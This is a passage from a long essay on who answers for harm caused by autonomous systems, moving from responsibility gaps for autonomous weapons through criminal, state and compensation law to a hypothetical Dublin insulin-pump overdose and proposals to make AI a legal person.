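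Another defence of the commander's responsibility uses a less demanding idea of control. Suppose a murderer builds a device that shoots one of two people at random. He doesn't control which of them dies, but he controls whether someone dies, because both would live if he didn't switch it on. A commander who could have chosen not to launch the weapon has this kind of control over the harm it does. The argument is convincing for harms that launches regularly cause, but less convincing for an atrocity that happens once in 10,000 launches. It also doesn't settle what the commander knew.

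### Punishing the machine

Sparrow considers whether an army could punish a robot by docking its wages, locking it up, shocking its damage sensors, or destroying it. He argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally serious, so that they would have to feel they had wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. But a robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to be destroyed in battle would be as grave as sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

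The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is a long reply to this objection, which its author calls "no appropriate subject of punishment". The strength of any such reply depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is to prevent a repeat, engineers can retrain the machine or switch it off, and it doesn't need to suffer. If the aim is deterrence, they can train other machines on the case. But they would do the same to a machine with a harmless fault, so these measures don't imply guilt. Punishment also condemns someone who could have understood why the act was wrong, and a family that has lost a son would get little from seeing an army delete the machine's software.

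Sparrow is right about present machines. Porter thinks a future machine could bear a small share of responsibility if it learned to act for the sake of others, though she calls this speculative.

The families may still want someone to suffer. Nyholm recounts an argument by the legal scholar John Danaher that there can be a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone after a robot kills but no one is a fitting target. It differs from a responsibility gap because it concerns what people want, so it could exist even if Porter is right that somebody must always answer. The risk is that people direct their anger at whoever stood nearest, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

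Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A defence minister might sign a statement accepting responsibility for everything a new weapon does. This can't make the minister guilty, just as offering to serve a friend's sentence for theft doesn't make someone a thief. But she could promise to explain each wrongful death in public and to resign after a grave one. Having to sign would also give her a strong reason to read the test reports first.

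### One drone, two orders

These disputes change depending on how much the weapon is allowed to decide. For example, the same drone could be given either of two orders. The first is "destroy the radar at this point", given after scouts have confirmed a radar on a hill, and the drone chooses only its route and when to dive. The second is "suppress air defences in this region", which allows the drone to search 3,600 square kilometres for six hours and attack whatever it classifies as part of the enemy's air defences.

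During the wider mission, the drone detects a lorry that has stopped at four missile batteries in one morning. It infers that the lorry supplies them and destroys it, but the driver was a civilian delivering bread. The drone had reasons for its choice, as in Sparrow's case, and its inference was plausible.

| What each could foresee | "Destroy the radar at this point" | "Suppress air defences in this region" |
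|---|---|---|
| Maker | How often the drone misses or hits the wrong object | That it will sometimes misjudge what belongs to an air defence, but not which objects |
| Commander | What it will hit and who is likely to be nearby | That it will attack things she has never seen |
| State that approved it | Whether the tests resemble this use | That no set of tests covers everything it might infer |
| Machine | Where it will strike, but not what a death means | Likely effects on the air defences, but not what a death means |

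If the drone kills a shepherd on the hill under the narrow order, either the scouts missed him, the commander ignored their report, or the drone strayed further than its maker said it would. An investigator can ask which of these happened, so there is no more of a gap in responsibility than if a shell had killed him.

Under the wider order, anyone could have foreseen deaths like this driver's, though not his in particular. Suppose tests had shown that one attack in 200 under such orders hits something it shouldn't. The chance of at least one wrongful strike would be about 39% over 100 attacks and about 92% over 500. A commander who orders 500 attacks therefore can't claim to be surprised by a wrongful death.

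Gunners have tables that show how widely their shells scatter at each range. The one-in-200 figure serves the same purpose for the drone. If nobody has measured it, or if the drone has kept learning since the tests, the commander has no such guide, and launching is a fault whatever the drone hits. It is also a fault to launch when the measured risk is too high for the people in the region, or when a narrower order would have done the job. In all these cases she knowingly accepted the unpredictability, so she can't use it as an excuse. The officials who approved the weapon share the fault if they let it into service untested.

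Suppose the drone was well tested and frozen, the region was nearly empty and no narrower order would have worked. The commander would still have to explain the death to the driver's family, but perhaps nobody would deserve blame. Carefully aimed shells also cause such deaths, which Sparrow accepts as accidents. His argument holds only if such deaths are typical of the weapon, and good testing and narrow orders can prevent that.

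*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) similarly argues that even a weapon nobody supervises can extend its users' will and leave them responsible. It distinguishes such systems from those to which users offload their will. The narrow order clearly extends the commander's will, but the wider one partly offloads it because the drone also decides what counts as an air defence.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) is stricter and would prohibit weapons that no human supervises, although it accepts that unpredictability need not rule out a weapon under restricted conditions. It suggests closing the gap with collective responsibility, in which everyone who contributed to a harm answers for it jointly. That fits the bread lorry well, as long as each of them still has to give an account.

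*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that the ethical problem is insufficient predictability rather than missing responsibility. It adds that AI systems can record what information they considered and which options they rejected more reliably than people can remember these things. A log might show that the drone linked the lorry to the batteries and never considered that it might be carrying food. If the army handed over the log, it would help a court a great deal.

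Sparrow has also softened his position. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have acknowledged, at least in specific settings, though he still finds something troubling in it.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Criminal courts can't convict a commander merely because a death is attributable to her, which is Porter's kind of responsibility. Prosecutors usually have to prove that she did a forbidden act and had a guilty state of mind. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes a case that is awkward for lawyers, in which an officer authorises one thing and the weapon does another. It draws on the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of existing doctrines that might cover such a case.

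Lawyers commonly distinguish three states of mind:

- *Intent*: she meant to kill civilians, or knew that her act would do so.
- *Recklessness*: she knew of a serious and unjustified risk to them and went ahead.
- *Negligence*: she didn't notice the risk, but should have.

A commander who programs the drone to attack a market acts with intent, even though the drone is autonomous. If she has read a report that it often attacks delivery lorries and still sends it over a busy road, she is reckless. If she has the report but sends the drone without reading it, she is negligent.

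International criminal law mainly covers the first of these commanders. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, generally requires intent and knowledge, and the court's judges have interpreted knowledge of a consequence as virtual certainty that it will follow. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. So whether the reckless commander is a war criminal might depend on which court hears the case.

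If one drone strike in 200 is wrongful, a commander who orders 1,000 strikes can be more than 99% sure that at least one will be. No court seems to have decided whether being nearly certain of harming some unknown person counts as intending to. It probably shouldn't count automatically, because a general who fires thousands of lawful shells is also nearly certain to kill some civilians by mistake. The test should be whether the commander could have reduced the number of wrongful strikes and chose not to.

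This gap is real, but it exists because states wrote the statute narrowly, not because of machines. States could add a crime of recklessly using a weapon whose effects nobody has adequately tested. National courts can already convict people of reckless or negligent killing, if a state is willing to prosecute its own officers.

### Can a programmer be guilty?

Prosecutors have tended to look at the user first. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was allegedly watching a television show on a phone. Investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber. The authorities dropped the criminal investigation of the company and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

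Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* starts from this case and asks when the people who write the software for cars and weapons could be guilty themselves. A long time and many other people's decisions separate them from the death, so the main obstacle is showing that they caused it. Bo's test is whether the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether guarding against it was part of the job.

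If a drone mistakes a bus for a tank because of badly designed recognition software, the programmer may be criminally responsible. If the mistake happens because outside workers mislabelled the training pictures and the programmer couldn't have known, the programmer probably isn't responsible. Jamming and disguised targets fall between these two cases. An enemy will obviously try them, so responsibility depends on whether the programmer could have protected the weapon against that kind of attack. Bo would not hold programmers responsible when an enemy changes tactics in ways that are hard to foresee and the weapon's training no longer fits the battlefield.

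Bo assumes that programmers don't yet know enough about flawed data and learning systems to have a legal duty of care over them. By late 2026 that assumption looks too generous to programmers. Engineers know that mislabelled pictures and unfamiliar surroundings cause errors, even if they can't say which ones, so a programmer who never checked a sample of the labels would have a poor excuse.

She also points out that weapons programmers may stay involved during a campaign, for example by adjusting target settings before an attack. An engineer who loosens the definition of "air defence" on the morning of the attack, knowing where the drone is going, is much more closely connected to the bread driver's death than one who wrote the navigation code three years earlier.

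### Why a machine is a poor subordinate

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that they neither ordered nor committed. Under the Rome Statute's rule on *command responsibility*, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

- forces under her effective command and control committed a crime that the court can try, as a result of her failure to control them properly;
- she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
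- she didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

The "should have known" standard makes this rule attractive for autonomous weapons, because a careless commander can be held responsible even if she lacked the intent that the ordinary rules require. But the rule applies only if somebody under her command committed a crime. A drone has no intentions of the kind the law requires, so when it destroys the bread lorry there may be no crime for her to have prevented. Nor does the duty to refer the culprit for prosecution make sense for a drone. Counting machines as part of her "forces" would also suggest that the drone is a wrongdoer she merely failed to restrain, when in fact she used it.

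The rule still applies to the people around the machine. If a drone crew recklessly launches over towns, and such launches are a crime, a colonel who knows about them and does nothing could be guilty under it.

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. It works better as a model than as a basis for charging someone over a machine's act. A new rule could keep its useful parts by requiring a commander to learn what the weapon has done on earlier missions, ground it when something goes wrong and report the failure. A commander who didn't do this would be guilty of breaking her own duty, and prosecutors wouldn't have to treat the weapon as having committed a crime.

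### The state

Sparrow's list of candidates leaves out the government that bought the weapon and sent it to war. Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001. Soldiers' conduct counts as the state's even when they disobey orders. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2005 when it held Uganda responsible for its army's abuses in the Congo, whether or not the soldiers had exceeded their authority.

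An autonomous drone should be an easier case, because soldiers launch it and it has no authority of its own to exceed. A government could hardly defend itself by saying that its weapon had disobeyed. A claimant would not first have to find a guilty programmer or commander, but would still have to show that the strike broke a rule. A reasonable mistake about a target may not break one.

A state responsible for a violation must stop it and make full reparation, which can include acknowledging what it did and apologising. That is close to what Sparrow thinks families are owed. It doesn't satisfy anyone who wants a person imprisoned, and it lets individuals avoid blame by leaving it with the state, unless the state also investigates them.

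The larger weakness is enforcement. International courts can usually hear a case only if the state has accepted their authority, and the driver's family generally can't bring one themselves. A government can also decline to answer, as the United States has so far done over Minab.

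## Compensation law: maker, operator or assigning party

Unlike the bread driver's family, a patient injured in a hospital can usually sue, but it is hard to decide which of several parties should pay. Courts have long decided this for human workers partly by asking how much freedom the worker had.

### Employees, contractors and control

Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a hospital porter carelessly tips a patient off a trolley, the patient can claim from the hospital. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable in this way, so a homeowner doesn't pay when her plumber's van hits a cyclist.

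English judges long used the *control test* to distinguish employees from contractors. In *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), Lord Justice Bramwell described a servant as someone subject to his master's command about how he does his work. If the person setting the task could specify only the result, the worker was a contractor. Under this test, the more latitude a worker had, the less likely that person was to have to pay for harm the worker caused.

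The test worked badly for skilled work. In *Hillyer v St Bartholomew's Hospital* (1909), a man was burned while under anaesthetic, and the Court of Appeal held that the hospital wasn't liable for what doctors and nurses did in the operating theatre because it couldn't direct their professional work. By 1951 judges had largely abandoned that view. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health*, a patient went into hospital with two stiff fingers and left with four stiff fingers, and the hospital had to pay even though no manager could have told the surgeon how to treat a hand. Courts now also consider who supplies the equipment, who takes the financial risk and whether the worker is part of the organisation.

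The contractor rule can still leave injured people without compensation. Barclays Bank sent job applicants to a self-employed doctor for medical examinations, and 126 people later alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The doctor had died and his heirs had received his estate, so the claimants sued the bank. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the bank wasn't liable, because the doctor had been in business on his own account.

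A hirer is still liable for her own carelessness in choosing an incompetent contractor, and for a wrong she told the contractor to commit. She may also have a *non-delegable duty*, which makes her liable for how the work is done, whoever does it. Judges have imposed such duties for unusually dangerous work. In 1934, a court held a company liable after photographers it had hired to take pictures inside a cinema set fire to the curtains with their magnesium flash.

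They have also imposed them for the care of dependent people. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury at a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority had a non-delegable duty to her. It gave five conditions:

- the injured person is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, as a pupil or patient is;
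- they already have a relationship that puts the injured person in the defendant's care;
- the injured person has no control over how the defendant provides that care;
- the defendant has handed part of that care to someone else;
- that someone else carried it out negligently.

### A contractor with no money

If courts treated a machine with wide latitude as an independent contractor, a hospital could reduce its liability by giving a drug pump looser orders. The hospital would be liable for the dose if it ordered the pump to "give 2 units at noon", because that order dictates the method. If it instead ordered the pump to "keep the patient stable by any suitable means", the pump would be liable, because the order specifies only a result. The patient would then have a claim against a machine that owns nothing. Even if a court could sell the pump, the sale might raise €5,000 towards €3 million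 of care.

The contractor rule makes sense for plumbers because a plumber can refuse a dangerous job, charge more for it, buy insurance and lose customers after an accident. A pump can do none of these things, so its freedom to choose a method is a poor reason to excuse the party that gave it that freedom from liability.

A better comparison is *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), in which the board hired out a crane with its driver to a firm that unloaded ships. The firm told the driver what to lift, but not how to work the crane. He injured a man, and told the court that he took no orders from anybody. The House of Lords held the board liable as his regular employer, even though the hire contract called him the firm's servant.

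A hospital likewise decides which patient a pump treats and within what range, while the maker decides how the algorithm calculates a dose and may keep changing that method through updates. By analogy, the maker would answer for a bad method and the hospital for giving the pump an unsuitable task.

The analogy fails when no human was careless. Vicarious liability and the duty in *Woodland* both depend on somebody having done wrong, as the negligent crane driver had. A pump has no legal duties, so it can't breach them even if it gives the wrong dose.

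### Agency law for software

Some scholars have looked to agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as an estate agent selling a house. The person they act for is the *principal*, roughly the assigning party. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that principals have to answer for harm because, if they could keep the profits from an agent's dealings and disown the damage, other people would stop dealing with agents.

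That argument is a good one for commerce, where a wary customer can go elsewhere. The case for making the principal pay is stronger when the machine harms a sedated patient or a man stopped by a police robot, because they never chose to deal with it and can't protect themselves by refusing.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law and economics to describe what can go wrong when people delegate to AI. In its hypothetical example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website without specifying which methods are acceptable, when the agent must ask for consent or whether it may pass work to other agents. A pump told to use "any suitable means" raises the same questions.

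Principals usually manage human agents by rewarding them, watching them and penalising misconduct. Kolt doubts that this will work for systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. A nurse may be careful partly because she could lose her licence, but that threat has no effect on a pump. Kolt concludes that regulators need new ways to see what these systems are doing and to assign liability for it.

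A basic objection is that American law defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and a pump can't consent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying the law directly and instead use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. For example, a human assistant can exceed a €500 spending limit, but a program can't if the payment system rejects larger sums. They also find that computer scientists have neglected one of an agent's main duties, loyalty to the principal, and want training to include it. For a hospital pump, loyalty could mean not favouring an expensive drug that the pump's maker also sells.

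This approach may prevent more injuries than a lawsuit would, but it doesn't compensate people for the ones that still happen. Applying all of agency law to machines could also give defendants a new excuse. Employers usually aren't liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing personal business, which a judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". A hospital might similarly argue that a pump that gave a strange dose had exceeded its authority. Courts should reject this argument because a pump has no personal business to pursue.

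*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, also in 2024, a US court allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, which has money to pay damages, rather than its software. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful or that something else caused the injury.

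### Judging conduct without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions, so any rule that depends on intent would leave no one liable for the harm the programs cause. They would hold the people and companies who design and use AI to *objective standards*, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. In their view, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with a machine.

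An objective standard would change some fields of law more than others. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a test that makes little sense for a chatbot. Accident law would change less because it already uses an objective standard. In 1837 an English court held that a man whose badly built haystack had caught fire was not excused by having done his honest best.

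Applied to the pump, the proposal fills the gap in vicarious liability. A court could ask whether a careful nurse would have given those doses and, if not, make the hospital pay, without deciding whether the pump had breached a duty.

Compensation is difficult because machines make different mistakes from people. Suppose nurses cause ten overdoses per 10,000 patients, six of them through carelessness. A pump causes four, but a careful nurse would have avoided three of them. The hospital would pay for none of the four if courts compared overall safety, but for three if they judged each dose, which is still half as many as it paid for with nurses. Judging each dose seems better, because the three patients get compensation and the hospital keeps most of its reason to switch to the safer machine.

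Another objection is that an objective standard can miss a choice the maker made much earlier. Examining what happened at the bedside may reveal less than examining what the maker knew and tested, and courts will have to do both. Blycha and colleagues report, for example, that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over alleged cyberattacks by its models, claiming that the company had developed and tested them without adequate safeguards. That claim is about the company's precautions, so nobody has to establish what a model intended.

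### The EU's new rule for makers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* applies to products that makers first sell or put into use from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law it replaces. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product. Its preamble extends this to software that runs on a remote server and treats AI providers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges assessing this must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Under the preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the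 harm it causes.

That covers Matthias's galloping robot dog. EU lawmakers say its maker should at least pay for the harm it causes. This seems right, because the maker can add the cost of accidents to the price of every dog, while an injured child's family would have to bear it alone.

Under the new law, a maker generally can't avoid liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale if the software was still under its control. It has that control as long as it can send updates. Under the preamble, a product that changes substantially through learning counts as newly released, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

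A maker also has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the maker still controlled the product, though member states may restrict this defence. The maker of a learning machine might argue that nobody could have discovered what its algorithm would learn. Judges should rarely accept this argument, since the general danger is well known, but the directive doesn't explain how the defence fits with liability for unexpected behaviour.

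The rules on evidence may help patients most. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, including a rule that it must keep logs;
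- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use;
- proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. In an AI case, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why its workings make her case hard to prove.

A contract can't limit this liability, so a cap like the $200 one in Doctronic's terms would have no effect on such a claim. Listing every possible side effect doesn't make a dangerous product safe either. For devices such as pacemakers, a court can treat one unit as defective because others from the same production series were. The EU's Court of Justice had already allowed this in 2015, in a case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and defibrillators.

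The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Robert Williams's 30 hours in custody in Detroit would not have qualified for compensation by themselves. The directive exempts open-source software that volunteers supply outside any commercial activity, which would protect the people who write code for home-made insulin systems. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells would be liable for the code.

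Governments have been slow to put the directive into national law. In June 2026 only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland hadn't published a draft by December 4, five days before the deadline, although its government had indicated it would be on time, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Delay could hurt patients, because a person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it.

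Britain may also start treating software and AI as products. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed this on October 8, 2026. Its consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Operators: duties without compensation

The directive makes manufacturers, importers and some sellers liable, but not a hospital that only uses a pump. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission's milder draft AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped patients with claims against users such as hospitals. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases and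 order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

The Commission formally withdrew the draft in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). It had announced the planned withdrawal that February, just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American pressure may have mattered, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. A parliamentary committee later called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

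The EU now relies more on preventing harm. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, describes this as an inversion, since lawmakers had begun in 2017 with the question of who pays. Their main preventive law, the AI Act, gives duties to *deployers*, meaning organisations that use AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

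- follow the maker's instructions;
- assign supervision to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may be dangerous even when used as instructed;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These duties won't apply to AI in medical devices for some time. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. The rules will now apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 and to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission has proposed applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, so they may never come fully under these rules.

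Article 26 does not itself entitle an injured patient to compensation, but a hospital that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. A patient has three years to sue the maker under the new directive, but a hospital may be free to delete the pump's logs after six months unless another law, such as one on medical records, requires it to keep them. The logs may therefore be gone before a court can order anyone to disclose them.

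### Britain's self-driving cars

Lawmakers can also decide in advance who answers for harm. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars the government has authorised to drive themselves. A 2018 statute covers compensation.

| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or software developer | How the car drives |
| Licensed operator, when nobody on board has to be ready to drive | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems |
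| User-in-charge, a person in the car who could take over | Taking over when the car asks, and matters such as insurance, but not how the car drives itself |
| Insurer | Paying injured people, then reclaiming the money from whoever was at fault |

While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge can't be convicted of offences such as speeding. She keeps this protection for a transition period after the car signals her to take over. Regulators can fine the authorised company or withdraw its authorisation, and it is a crime for the company to hide important safety information. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

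A pedestrian hit by such a car would claim from the insurer, without having to find out whether a camera, the software or a missed update was to blame. The companies would argue about that among themselves. Hospital patients have no arrangement as good. It was easier to create for cars because drivers already had to carry insurance and lawmakers could measure a machine against a careful and competent human driver. A machine that sets drug doses is harder to measure this way, because doctors often disagree about the right dose.

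### Two bills in Congress

Two US Senate bills from 2025 would divide responsibility in nearly opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and what their limits are, and they would not be protected if they acted recklessly.

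The RISE Act has a sensible aim, since a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses can avoid relying on it for the wrong patient. But it suits a program that advises a doctor better than a pump that changes the dose 288 times a day, because it would make the doctor liable for dose changes she never saw. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

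### One overdose in Dublin

Ireland has both English-style rules on negligence and the EU directive, so a single injury there can show how they differ. Suppose in late 2027, with the directive in Irish law, a Dublin hospital starts using a new self-adjusting insulin pump. A doctor sets it to keep a patient's glucose in range with at most 2 units an hour. Overnight its sensor drifts and reads too high, so the pump runs at the cap for four hours and gives 8 units. An alarm sounds after one hour. The nurse silences it, meaning to come back, and returns three hours later. The patient has brain damage and will need care costing €3 million. Experts agree she would have recovered fully if someone had stopped the pump within two hours.

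In *negligence*, she must prove that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and thereby caused the injury. The nurse owed her a duty, and a competent nurse would have checked her. She can prove causation because, when the alarm sounded, there was still an hour left to prevent the damage. If it had first sounded after three hours, the nurse's mistake would have caused at most part of the harm. The hospital may itself have been negligent, for instance if it left one nurse in charge of two wards.

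Under *vicarious liability*, the hospital pays for the nurse's negligence even if its staffing was faultless. In a public hospital, the money would normally come from the state's indemnity scheme.

Now suppose the alarm never sounded and the nurse made all her rounds on time. If the doctor's cap was also reasonable, no employee did anything wrong, so the hospital has nothing to be vicariously liable for. A judge who followed Ayres and Balkin could still ask whether a careful nurse would have kept giving insulin at the maximum rate, at night, to a patient who hadn't eaten for hours. No Irish court appears to have taken this approach.

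Under the *new EU rules*, she sues the maker. Her blood tests and the amount of insulin missing from the pump make her claim plausible, so the court orders the maker to disclose its logs and test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it complies but her experts still can't explain the algorithm, she may need to show only that a defect was likely. The maker can hardly claim that sensor drift was undiscoverable, because regulators have warned about it for years.

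| Claim | Who pays | What she must prove | If no alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness that caused the injury | Fails, unless the cap or the hospital's procedures were careless |
| Vicarious liability | The hospital | An employee's carelessness that caused the injury | Fails |
| New EU rules | The maker | A defect that caused the injury | Becomes easier, because a pump should detect such a fault |

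Despite the nurse's mistake, the patient can collect the full €3 million from the maker. The maker can then ask a court to make the hospital contribute. If the judge put 40% of the responsibility on the hospital, the hospital would repay the maker €1.2 million.

Small changes in the facts could change who pays. If the hospital had failed to install a safety update the maker had supplied, the maker would probably not be liable for the missing update, and the patient would have to claim against the hospital in negligence. If the hospital's own engineers had retrained the algorithm on local patients, that might count as a substantial modification, and the hospital would then be liable as a manufacturer. In the United States, the maker's liability could depend on how the pump reached the market, as it does for defibrillators.

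If the pump was as safe as anyone could expect and the patient reacted in a way nobody could have predicted, all three claims fail. She would then depend on public benefits and her own insurance. New Zealand avoids this result for many medical injuries with a public scheme that pays without proof of fault. In return, patients mostly give up the right to sue. The EU directive allows such schemes.

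### Making the machine a legal person

Another proposal is to make the machine itself liable, so that a patient harmed by a pump could sue the pump. Companies are already *legal persons*, which means they can own property, make contracts and be sued, and the law doesn't require them to have feelings. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether AI could also be a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

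The best argument for this is that if every pump had to hold a €5 million fund or insurance policy, an injured patient could claim from it without finding out whether the sensor company, the software company or the hospital was at fault. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further and argue that future AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, partly because an AI with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with people.

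In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea, and in 2020 the Parliament rejected legal personality for AI. The main problem with the idea is that somebody has to provide the money. If the maker or hospital must pay for the pump's insurance, lawmakers could require that party to carry it, as Britain does for self-driving cars. The patient would get the same €5 million, and nobody would have to decide whether a pump can be a party to a lawsuit.

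Unless someone has to fund the machine properly, making it a legal person would protect its maker at the expense of the people it harms. Shareholders aren't normally liable for their company's debts, and a maker could use the same principle by turning each pump into a separate legal person with €10,000 in the bank. The brain-damaged patient could win €3 million in court but collect only €10,000, while the maker kept the profits from every pump it had sold. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warn that people could use artificial persons in this way to escape liability.

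This objection applies to machines like today's, which have no interests of their own. It would be weaker against an AI that earned money, cared about keeping it and changed its behaviour to avoid paying damages. Even then, the people who built and deployed the AI would have had the first chance to prevent the injury, so its liability should add to theirs instead of replacing it.

Some US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and make owners or users responsible for the harm their AI causes. Blycha and colleagues would instead register each AI system to an identified person or company, much as governments register cars. They are promoting their own design for such a register, but the idea would help injured people, who may not know whose machine hurt them.
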